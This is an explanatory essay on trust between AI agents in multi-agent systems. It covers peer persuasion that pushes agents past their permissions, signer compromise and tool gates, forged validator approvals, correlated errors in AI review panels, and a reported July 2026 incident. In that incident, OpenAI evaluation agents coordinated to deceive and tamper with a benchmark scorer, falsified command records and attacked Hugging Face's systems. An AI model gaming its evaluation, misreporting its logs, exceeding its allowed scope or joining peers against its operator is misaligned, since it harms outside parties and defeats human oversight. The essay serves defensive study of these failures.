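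Mao and colleagues then tried to help one model, Minimax-M3, by attesting that the displayed identities were genuine. The score for harm at the end of the task rose under all three kinds of agent software, from 17.6 to 24.1, from 20.6 to 23.4, and from 16.7 to 16.9, though the last increase is too small to matter. They argue that attestation keeps the identity cue and makes it more credible. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm score rose slightly under two of the three kinds of software, so hiding them isn't a reliable remedy either.

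A peer can be authentic and honest about the facts and still talk an agent into exceeding its permissions. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to draft a document but needs separate approval to publish it. A peer that has agreed to help with the draft asks the agent to publish it. In one version of Boots's test, the peer added that the agent had already agreed to help and should follow through. The earlier agreement and the request were the same in both versions, but the appeal to that agreement raised unauthorised requests from 43.3% to 96.7%. The agent's decisions about the evidence remained sound. Boots tested only Qwen3-4B, a very small model, and a stronger one might well resist such a simple appeal.

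*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that higher trust between agents made them both more successful at their tasks and more likely to reveal information they should have withheld.

### How many signers an attacker needs

An operator who can't rely on B's scepticism can require more signatures. Zhu and colleagues measure the protection by what they call the authority cut, the smallest number of signers whose compromise lets an attacker build a valid proof of a false claim. If 𝒬 is the collection of signer sets that the policy accepts for an action, the cut is

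κ = min |Q|, over all Q in 𝒬.

If the manager's signature is enough, 𝒬 contains only {manager} and κ is 1. Under a two-of-three rule for the manager, the accountant and the director, 𝒬 contains {manager, accountant}, {manager, director} and {accountant, director}. Each set has two members, so κ is 2. Producing a valid proof would take two compromised signers, who could be any two of the three. If the company also lets the director approve urgent payments alone, κ drops back to 1, no matter how many signatures ordinary payments need.

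The risk, unlike the cut, depends on how likely a compromise is. Suppose an attacker compromises each signer independently with probability p. The attacker can then produce a valid proof of a false claim with probability p under the one-signer rule and 3p²(1 − p) + p³ under two of three. If p is 10%, these probabilities are 10% and 2.8%. Requiring both of two named signers would lower the risk to 1%, but then one absent signer can hold up every payment. If the three signers are copies of one agent that read the same receipt, a single planted instruction may compromise them all, and the risk under two of three could be close to 10% again.

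Zhu and colleagues state that the cut assumes signers control their keys separately and nobody forges or shares a key. It also assumes that uncompromised signers never sign an unsupported false claim, which excludes cases where honest signers make the same mistake together. The code that checks the proof cannot independently verify whether the claim is true.

A separate question is whether an agent requests an action when no valid proof is possible. The table shows how often Claude and Nemotron requested the protected action when the claims were false, by number of compromised signers.

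| Policy | κ | None compromised | One compromised | Two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1 | Claude 0%, Nemotron 50.0% | Claude 40.0%, Nemotron 66.7% | Claude 40.0%, Nemotron 73.3% |
| Two named signers | 2 | Claude 0%, Nemotron 50.0% | Claude 0%, Nemotron 63.3% | Claude 33.3%, Nemotron 70.0% |
| Two of three | 2 | Claude 0%, Nemotron 40.0% | Claude 0%, Nemotron 46.7% | Claude 3.3%, Nemotron 73.3% |

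Claude requested the action only once enough signers were compromised to produce a valid proof, while Nemotron often requested it even when too few were. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude's low rate of acting on false claims (3.3%) is weak evidence of resistance because it acted on only 0.8% of true claims, so honest employees would almost never have received their money.

A further experiment, with Llama, followed the requests through to the tool. No false claim led to a completed action when too few signers were compromised, but every false claim did when enough were, under all three policies. This confirms that the tool lets a false claim through when the signatures satisfy the policy. The result is weak evidence about models in general, because Zhu and colleagues included only models that behaved as expected in a trial run, which excluded Claude and Nemotron. Llama had also acted on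 98.3% of unsigned claims in the experiment on labels.

### A gate in front of the tool

A tool gate is ordinary code that checks fixed conditions before the tool carries out an agent's request. Zhu and colleagues gave each of the four models 240 false claims with invalid proofs. Llama requested the action in 54.2% of cases, Nemotron in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude in none. The gate blocked all 257 requests. This was guaranteed, because the code accepts only valid proofs and the agents had no other way to reach the tool. An operator can therefore replace Claude with Llama without letting more invalid proofs through.

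After each refusal, the agent received an up-to-date copy of the official record, which contained the answer, and in all 257 cases it then chose the safe alternative.

Models can detect some defects. When Zhu and colleagues reused an old proof, requests fell by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron, but only 3.3 for Llama. A model can read a date in the text, but it can't tell from a description of a signature whether the signature is valid, so the gate has to check that.

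The gate also needs a reliable statement of what the user allowed. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 600 office tasks and no attacker. Each user asked for some preparatory work and reserved certain actions, such as sending or paying, for their own approval. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. This rose to 19.8% when supervising agents passed the work down through three levels, because the restriction could get lost along the way.

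One of the two defences compared every tool call with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models tested, and the share of completed tasks fell by only 1.6 points. The other defence passed a list of permissions from agent to agent, and each agent could narrow the list but not widen it. This blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the work required and lowered the share of completed tasks by up to 36.3 points. Designs such as InterSAGE, in which delegated permissions can only shrink, could have the same problem. They prevent an agent from gaining authority, but may leave the agent at the end of the chain with too little to do its job.

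A gate that judges requests one at a time can miss a limit that applies to all of them together. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who collects credits from several service agents. Each credit is within the issuing agent's limit, but the total exceeds the company's cap. To prevent this, the gate would have to keep a running total for each customer.

Zhu and colleagues used artificial tasks, so their percentages don't indicate how often such failures happen in real companies. They also tested delivery, authorisation and execution mostly in separate experiments. An attempt to study the whole chain gave no usable results because messages from the relaying agents failed a format check.

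### When the reviewer itself is compromised

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete but simple chain. A Supervisor, which was ordinary code, passed each task to a Researcher, which retrieved information. A Validator then reviewed the task and approved or rejected it, and an Executor carried out approved actions on a database of email records. The Researcher and the Validator used the same open model, a version of Gemma 4. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 were unsafe.

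In the main attack, Safin and colleagues replaced the Validator with a routine that forged an approval and signed it with the genuine key. Without further protection, the Executor carried out every unsafe action. They then had the Executor make two checks before using the tools. It required a signed, single-use token tied to the task, and it compared the action with a separate written policy. With both checks, it carried out no unsafe actions and still completed every safe one, even though the Validator remained compromised.

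Safin and colleagues tested the token and the policy separately to see which was responsible for the protection. The token alone made no difference, as one would expect against an attacker who holds the key, and the policy alone protected as well as both together. They write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". The token should still stop attackers who don't have the key, but they did not test this.

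Their other attack left the Validator in place and put a forged approval into a document that the Researcher retrieved. The model erred toward caution, approving none of the unsafe tasks but rejecting 49.1% of the safe ones. When Safin and colleagues added an agent that removed such claims before the review, wrongful rejections fell to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped those. The forged approval was very conspicuous, with its own confidence score and statement of origin, and a subtler one might have been more successful.

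These results come from one model and one pipeline, with three runs for most conditions and a single run for the comparison of token and policy. Safin and colleagues first used a policy copied from the labels they graded the tasks with, so it could hardly fail. They repeated the test with a handwritten list of which actions are allowed on which data. This again stopped every unsafe action, but the same group wrote both the list and the tasks.

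The list was also used on an easier problem than a gate in front of B's payment tool would face. It checked only the type of action and the data involved, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, so those two things were enough to identify every unsafe task. But paying $100 to an employee is the same action on the same data whether or not the manager approved it. A policy that allows A to report approvals of up to $500 and B to pay them would let the false claim through. To stop it, the gate would have to look up the approval in the manager's own records.

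## Reviewers who follow the protocol and are wrong together

Some requests have no record that a gate can look up. The safety of a change to a company's network, for example, is often a matter of judgement, so an operator may have several AI reviewers vote on it. Suppose there are seven reviewers, each approves 10% of bad requests, and the rule requires five approvals. A bad request is then very unlikely to get through, but only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

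*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives an example of reviewers who follow the protocol and are wrong together. Several AI reviewers are asked whether an account that can only read a production system should be allowed to change it. They all get the same request and the same evidence. None of them is a traitor, and each proves its identity, answers in time and signs one vote. Enough of them approve the change, and it breaches a boundary that was supposed to isolate the system.

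He and Yu call this an honest quorum, but "honest" means only that the reviewers follow the protocol by voting under their own identities, responding, and never signing two conflicting votes. Their judgement can still be wrong, and they can even have bad intentions, which honesty in the ordinary sense would rule out.

This was less of a problem in older systems. When several computers keep copies of a ledger, ordinary code checks whether an account holds enough money for a transfer. Every computer that runs the code properly gets the same correct answer, so the system only needs to limit how many computers misbehave. A language model judging whether a change is safe can follow the protocol and still be wrong, and the other reviewers may be wrong in the same way.

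### Why counting approvals cannot establish the truth

He and Yu's model has n reviewers, of whom at most f are Byzantine. A request passes once q different reviewers have signed approvals of it, all based on the same evidence.

One example is enough to prove that agreement does not imply a valid decision. A group with no Byzantine reviewers receives a bad request, which q reviewers approve while the rest abstain. The signatures are genuine and nobody has voted twice, so the approvals satisfy the rule. Any agreement protocol that accepts properly signed approvals will then lead everyone to the same wrong decision. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often.

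A second theorem covers every rule that considers only who signed and how they voted, including rules that give some reviewers more weight. To approve anything, such a rule must accept some set of votes. Reviewers could cast those same votes whether or not the manager approved the $100 expense, with the same claim and receipt. The rule would have the same input both times, so it would accept both times. Unless something limits how reviewers err, they could make this mistake every time. Lieutenant 1 had the same problem among the three generals, because two different situations produced the same messages.

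Votes provide some evidence, but how much depends on what is known about the voters' errors. He and Yu list four things that could supply the missing assurance: a deterministic check of the request, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a limit on how many reviewers will wrongly approve the same request. The first three check the claim by some means other than a vote, so an operator who relies on voting alone needs the fourth.

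Copies of one model make it hard to limit the risk of a wrong approval. Suppose a group contains enough copies to reach the approval threshold by themselves, and a badly worded policy document makes all of them approve the same bad request. The request then passes. This is a common-mode error, in which one cause makes several agents wrong at once, and the risk of a wrong approval is at least as high as the probability of this error. Adding more copies doesn't lower that minimum. To lower it, the operator has to make the shared error rarer or raise the threshold until the copies also need approvals from reviewers the error doesn't affect.

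### Seven reviewers and five approvals

The mathematical case for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) sets out its assumptions. Voters choose between two options, all are equally reliable, each is right more often than wrong, and they decide independently. Under these conditions, a majority vote becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching 100%. If each voter is right 90% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 97.2% of the time, and a majority vote among seven is right 99.7% of the time.

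Later versions of the theorem relax some of these assumptions, for instance by allowing voters of different ability or limited correlation between votes. In Karge's version, voters learn from feedback how reliable they are and abstain if they aren't confident enough. This removes weak voters, but the theorem still assumes that their private judgements are independent. Seven generally reliable voters with the same blind spot would all be confident enough to vote.

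In the example with seven reviewers, the probability that at least five independently approve a bad request is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about 0.018%. The three terms are the probabilities that exactly five, six and seven reviewers are wrong.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as an outdated page in the evidence, fools all seven reviewers in 2% of cases. Each reviewer also errs independently in about 8.2% of the remaining cases, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The probability of a wrong approval is now at least 2%, more than a hundred times as high as before. Testing the reviewers one at a time would show a 10% error rate in both situations.

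If seventy reviewers made mistakes independently and fifty had to approve, a bad request would practically never get through. But if the outdated page fooled all seventy, the risk would still be 2%.

Measuring the correlation between any two reviewers' errors helps but is not enough. In the example with the shared cause, that correlation is only about 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the two always err together. In another group of seven, a random four might err together in 9.3% of cases, one might err alone in 32.9%, and nobody might err in the rest. Each reviewer is again wrong 10% of the time, and the correlation between any two is again 0.18, but five of them never err together, so a bad request never passes. He and Yu make the general point that the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations are compatible with very different risks of a large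 group being wrong.

### What wrong and missing votes add to the size of a group

He and Yu therefore directly measure how many reviewers are wrong at the same time. They add two numbers, which they call budgets, to the usual limit f on Byzantine participants. Neither budget includes the Byzantine reviewers.

- The budget for wrong approvals, e, is the smallest number that the count of wrong approvals of a bad request exceeds with a probability of at most δ.
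- The budget for unusable votes, u, does the same for a good request, with a permitted probability of ε. A vote is unusable if the reviewer rejects the good request, abstains, answers too late, or describes the request in a way that doesn't match the other votes.

The threshold q has to meet three conditions:

1. A bad request must not pass. It can collect f approvals from Byzantine reviewers and e from mistaken ones, so q > f + e.
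2. Two conflicting decisions must not both pass. As in the classical quorum rule, any two sets of q reviewers must share more than f members, so 2q − n > f. Mistaken reviewers don't affect this condition, because they sign only one of the two decisions.
3. A good request must be able to pass. The f Byzantine reviewers may refuse to vote and u others may cast unusable votes, so q ≤ n − f − u.

A suitable threshold exists if the group is large enough to satisfy both

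n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u.

When both budgets are zero, the second inequality becomes the classical n > 3f. The guarantee against conflicting decisions always holds if at most f reviewers are Byzantine. The probability that the other two guarantees both hold is at least 1 − δ − ε.

He and Yu illustrate the conditions with invented figures for seven reviewers, one of them Byzantine. If the seven are copies of one model, with e = 5 and u = 2, the first condition requires seven approvals and the third allows at most four, so no threshold works. For a mixed group with e = 2 and u = 1, only a threshold of five works.

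According to the formula, ten reviewers would be enough for the first group if its budgets stayed the same. But the same errors would fool additional copies of the model, so e would grow with the group. If a cause more likely than δ fools every copy, e equals n − f. The first condition then becomes q > n, which no group of any size can meet.

The budgets also depend on how much risk the operator accepts. The table applies the definition to the earlier example, in which none of the seven reviewers is Byzantine.

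| | Separate errors only | Shared cause in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of at least five wrong approvals | 0.018% | 2.0% |
| Budget e if δ is 5% | 2 | 2 |
| Budget e if δ is 1% | 3 | 7 |

An operator who sets δ at 5% can't tell the two groups apart, because the shared cause is rarer than the risk the operator accepts. At 1%, the second group has no workable threshold. He and Yu use 5% in their illustration, which is too lenient for a payment system that handles thousands of requests.

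### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers first encountered this problem with ordinary software. Physical parts wear out independently, so a spare makes a machine much more reliable. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that mistakes in a program's design need not be independent. N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, was meant to make them independent. Several teams write the same program without contact with each other, all versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce.

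The method depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions of one program that programmers at two universities had written independently from the same specification. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that each version was extremely reliable by itself, but that several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. The programmers had worked separately, but they shared a specification, and some inputs are hard for everyone to handle correctly.

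Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had examined only whether failures were statistically independent. Their finding is compatible with the view that three versions are safer than one. But it means that multiplying the members' failure rates, which is how the 0.018% figure was calculated, does not give the failure rate of the group. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program.

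### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies share many things, including much of their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. In one dataset, each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would match a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models agreed more often if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so an operator who builds a panel from the best models available is more likely to get reviewers that make the same mistakes.

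The effect also appears in the test of legal knowledge in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote overruled a correct answer on about 14% of them.

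These agreement rates don't directly measure the risk of wrong approvals. When a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Reviewers who can only approve or reject can be wrong about a bad request only by approving it, so all mistaken reviewers agree. The risk for such a panel depends on how often its reviewers are wrong about the same requests.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to answering it. Nine leading models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it, and Kohli compared their verdicts with those of 100 people per item. The nine models provided only about as much information as two independent voters. A standard formula from statistics shows why more judges would hardly help. If every pair of voters has the same correlation ρ, then n votes are worth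 about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine votes are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation a thousand votes are worth less than 2.3.

Even a judge's high confidence does little to rule out a shared error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 errors that one automated judge had made with high confidence and gave the same cases to three language models, which repeated 80, 81 and 81 of the errors. Some of these judgments may have been correct despite differing from the official label, because human raters were unanimous on only 10 of the 72 cases that several people had rated.

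Shared mistakes can also come from what the reviewers read just before they vote. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) had six open models check items from six safety datasets, first alone and then after a message from a supposed peer. When the message gave the wrong label, the average reviewer's false-alarm rate on harmless items was 87.5%, compared with 56.5% when the peer was silent, and the panel's rate rose from 43.0% to 100%. Once most reviewers are more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote makes errors more likely, which is the jury theorem in reverse. The message mainly caused false alarms, so in He and Yu's terms it used up the budget for unusable votes. An attacker could use such a message to block good requests, but the experiment gives less reason to think it would get bad ones approved.

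A panel that averages scores instead of counting votes is also vulnerable to a single judge that fails in a biased way, for instance by flattering whoever wrote the text. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) shows that one such judge can distort the average however many judges there are, and replaces the average with a more robust rule. This rule protects the panel from a few bad judges, but not from an error that most of them make.

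### A test of diverse review panels

Diversity can help even if it falls short of independence, since nine judges worth two independent votes are still better than an average judge. Kohli mentions an earlier study in which panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets, but adds that the study compared the panels with the average judge, which a panel beats almost automatically. An operator could use the best judge instead, which would have been the better choice in the test on Colombian law.

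The most striking figures in favour of diversity come from He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, a paper they published in June, a month before their theorems. Their system reviews changes that an AI agent wants to make to cloud infrastructure:

1. The agent submits the change together with a signed log of what it read and did beforehand.
2. Software estimates how much damage the change could do and selects two, four or seven reviewers accordingly. They run on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.
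3. Each reviewer examines the change in isolation, without being able to carry it out, and signs a vote. Votes carry more weight if the reviewer has been reliable in the past.
4. The change passes if the weighted approvals reach a threshold and no reviewer with a veto firmly objects.
5. A gate checks the signatures, the choice of reviewers and the result before it carries out the change.

He and Yu tested this on 500 invented scenarios, which they generated from templates. The bad changes included deleting the only working backup and opening administrative ports to the public internet. They reserved 120 of the bad changes for the final test and ran each five times.

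| Who reviews the change | Bad changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules without a language model | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel running on one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A diverse panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel whose members all ran on one model did no better than an agent checking its own work, as one would expect if the members made the same errors. The diverse panel approved a bad change in about two of 600 runs.

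The difference between the panels can't be attributed to diversity alone. Every member of the uniform panel ran on a compact, fast model, while the diverse panel could also use two much stronger ones. A fairer comparison would have included a panel of copies of the strongest model. The roles also mattered. When He and Yu gave the reviewers generic roles, the diverse panel approved 14.8% of the bad changes. One of the original roles was to check backups and recovery, which some of the bad changes endangered, and real hazards may not match the reviewers' roles so closely. Removing the vetoes raised wrong approvals to 3.7%.

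The system also caps the correlation between any two reviewers. As the two groups with a correlation of 0.18 show, such a cap doesn't by itself limit the risk that five or more are wrong together. He and Yu examined that risk separately by recombining the recorded votes so that errors coincided more often. Wrong approvals by the diverse panel rose from 0.1% with uncorrelated errors to 8.4% with fully correlated ones. He and Yu's figure of 0.3% therefore applies only if the reviewers' errors coincide about as rarely as they did in these scenarios.

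### Different models reading the same evidence

Reviewers that run on different models may still all read the same faulty report. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, September 2026) proposes counting sources of error instead of reviewers. Its measure is the smallest number of faults in those sources that can reach enough reviewers to approve a request. If approval requires three of five reviewers, and three of the five rely on the same monitoring service, the measure is 1, because one fault in that service can reach all three.

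Adding two reviewers who use other sources doesn't help if three approvals are still enough, since the same three can still approve the request. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers can never raise the measure if the threshold stays fixed. The operator has to raise the threshold or give some of the existing reviewers different sources. If four of the seven reviewers had to approve, a fault in the monitoring service would no longer be enough to get the request through.

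They compared the two kinds of diversity in a simulation where an action needed approval from two of three reviewers. The table shows how often the group approved a bad action when one source was faulty.

| | All reviewers use the faulty source | Each reviewer uses a different source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| Three different models | 96.8% | 6.7% |

The simulation confirms that the mathematics works as intended, but these figures are not evidence about language models, because the simulation contained none. He and Yu programmed each reviewer who received faulty information to err with a high, fixed probability, independently of the others. Simulating different models made no difference because the program had no way for one model to notice a fault that another had missed.

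To find out how real models behave, He and Yu prepared a benchmark of 120 tasks, 80 with an unsafe proposal and 40 with a safe one. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while the network logs and the database's own status show active connections. The benchmark tests the same four combinations of models and sources as the table. He and Yu have fixed the tasks and the procedure but have not yet run the benchmark on real models.

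The theorems, the panel test and the benchmark all come from the same two researchers, He and Yu, as parts of a project called OpenKedge. This matters little for the theorems, because anyone can check the proofs. It matters more for the claim that diverse panels almost eliminate wrong approvals, because they designed the system, wrote the scenarios and decided which changes counted as bad. The evidence that programs and models share errors is much stronger, because several unrelated groups have found shared errors using different methods.

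### What would show that diversity helps

He and Yu treat diversity as a hypothesis to test. In their view, a list of different suppliers proves nothing unless the operator can show that the mix lowers e or u for the kind of request the panel will handle. They propose changing one thing at a time, such as the model, prompt, supplier, information source or tools, while keeping the tasks the same. For each bad request, the tester counts how many reviewers approve it. The largest counts matter more than the average, because a bad request gets through only when enough reviewers approve it to reach the threshold.

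The tasks need answers that somebody can establish without asking the reviewers, and some should be of a kind not used to choose the panel. The test should also include attacks on whatever the reviewers have in common, such as a poisoned document that they all read. This is necessary because, in the experiment with the misleading peer message, reviewers who had first judged the items alone behaved very differently once they had all seen the same message.

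A fair comparison would also include the best single reviewer and a panel of copies of that reviewer. If a mixed panel beats only the average reviewer, the operator may be better off paying for one good model.

Very small risks are especially hard to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can show that separately written versions of life-critical software fail independently at the extremely low failure rates required. The same arithmetic applies to review panels. If a panel rejects all of 500 different bad requests, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate of wrong approvals is below about 0.6%. To confirm the 0.018% rate in the example of seven independent reviewers, the panel would have to reject about 17,000 bad requests with no wrong approvals. He and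 Yu would let the results expire after about 30 days, or as soon as a supplier updates one of the models, and the operator would then have to retest the panel.

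## The OpenAI evaluation agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents together broke OpenAI's rules. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so, unlike reviewers in an honest quorum, who approve a bad request by mistake. All of the agents were genuine instances of OpenAI's models that OpenAI had launched itself, and nobody has reported an outsider steering them. They were misaligned rather than compromised, so checking their identities would have found nothing wrong.

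*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. The three work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report in August, on the same day as theirs.

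OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details. Readers on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that a report on such terms is not truly independent. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and can't rule out that it misled them.

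### From impossible tasks to an attack

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models can exploit software flaws. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

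To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a secret string from a program by exploiting one specified flaw. This was impossible in some tasks. On 8 July, agents began leaving each other messages in a shared internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. One had concluded that its task could not be solved and asked for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved.

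The agents soon worked out how to compute the secret string for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string the wrong way. So they organised large projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified the record of a command they had run, although Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the technique. An operator who wants to use an agent's log as evidence has to store it where the agent can't alter it.

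The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of these projects. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day agents broke into the company's production systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

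OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to its labels, 97 agents gave an interest in the scorer as a reason, 89 an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts, 25 an assignment from another agent and 21 a wish to help peers. The model labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. The two motives can also overlap, since an old transcript might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it.

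### What share of the agents joined

The 700 attackers were about 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board. In the theory of Byzantine agreement, a group of 1,200 can withstand at most 399 faulty members under the one-third limit and 599 under the one-half limit. To withstand 700, the group would need at least 2,101 members under the first limit or 1,401 under the second. If the additional members were copies of the same model with the same kind of task, many of them would presumably join the attack too.

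The 58% figure probably understates how willing the agents on the board were to join the attack, because some of the 1,200 had stopped running before it began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The share was much smaller among all the agents OpenAI launched. If it launched 20,000, for example, 700 would be 3.5%. But most agents never found the board, so nobody knows what they would have done there. The agents that did find it were also not a random sample, since those with impossible tasks were more likely to look for another way to pass.

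These figures describe one incident, in which many agents had impossible tasks and a lot of time, so they don't show how often AI agents in general act against their operators. In OpenAI's later experiments, running the models with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of other incidents that METR has documented across the major AI companies. Calculating a rate from them would also require knowing how many comparable runs passed without incident.

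### Why no voting threshold would have helped

Suppose 1,200 agents have to vote on every action, 700 of them are misaligned, and an action needs q votes. If q is 700 or less, the misaligned agents can approve any action on their own. If q is more than 700, the other 500 can't approve anything without some of their votes. As with the review panels, no threshold can both stop bad actions and let good ones through unless fewer than half the agents are faulty. If votes had to be unanimous, one honest agent could block an attack, but one misaligned agent could also block all useful work.

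A guarantee against f faulty agents no longer holds once more than f are faulty, and copies of one model tend to go wrong together, so almost none of the agents may be misaligned one day and almost all of them another. OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents astray, and this combination affected hundreds of agents at once. Participation on the board rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. An operator who had estimated f from the agents' behaviour on solvable tasks would have set it far too low.

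The result resembles one outdated page misleading a whole review panel, but here many agents recognised that the action was wrong. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A smaller panel drawn from the same agents would have done little better. Suppose a panel has seven reviewers and requires five approvals, and agents approve whatever they would be willing to do themselves. If each reviewer independently has a 58% chance of supporting a bad action, the action passes 38% of the time. If that chance is 90%, it passes 97% of the time. Mixing the two models would not have reliably fixed this, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack. Both models come from OpenAI, so the incident provides little evidence about how a panel with models from several companies would perform.

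### How the agents treated each other's messages

An agent that joins an attack on an outside company doesn't necessarily lie to its peers, so 58% is not an estimate of how many would send agent B a false report about an expense. Most of the evidence shows these agents sharing what they had found, often when it didn't help with their own tasks. However, none of the twelve searches that Wijk and colleagues ran across all the transcripts looked for agents lying to each other, so some may have lied unnoticed. One agent considered keeping a method from the others until it had finished using it, partly to avoid a rush.

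The agents often checked important technical claims. When one suggested how to compute the secret strings, another obtained the real string for its own task and confirmed that it matched the computed one. A second agent reproduced the first successful intrusion technique before hundreds of others turned to the attack. When another agent predicted when the test machines would next restart, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. Agents that had raised false alarms posted corrections and apologies.

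The agents accepted other claims without checking them. One agent, which later directed much of the work on the board, inherited a file of notes from an agent with the same task. Its predecessor had written that it had already inspected a certain piece of code, so the later agent decided not to inspect it.

The agents' most damaging error was believing that the scorer read transcripts. A reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that this was a reasonable inference, because the benchmark's public code includes such a check. Hundreds of agents worked for days to get around the check, which OpenAI was not using.

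The same belief led agents to put pressure on each other. Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task, and recruiters looked for volunteers that had little time left or had already seen their secret string. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. A recruiter urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had nothing to lose because it had seen the string and that the results would save hundreds of others. The agent noted in its reasoning that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining time, but it decided to keep the promise. The recruiter appears to have believed its own argument, but the agent did have something to lose, because it could have submitted the string and passed.

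At first the board had no authentication, so anyone could post under any name. The agents chose their own names and mostly kept to them. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had mixed up two names, posted as somebody else and accidentally triggered an action. The agents responded by introducing digital signatures. An agent posted a public key next to its name and signed its later messages, especially instructions to proceed or wait. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages.

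The scheme showed that the same key had signed a series of messages, but nothing verified an agent's first claim to a name. Some agents checked the signatures carefully. At least one saw that a script appeared to be signed, considered checking the signature, and ran the script without doing so. When the signatures worked, they helped the agents coordinate their unauthorised activities. The agent that posted the first key was also one of the main coordinators of that day's hacking.

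OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist manipulation "over non-verified channels". This should help when a message comes from a stranger or an impostor. But the agents on the board really were peers, and they could have sent the same invitations to join the attack over a verified channel.

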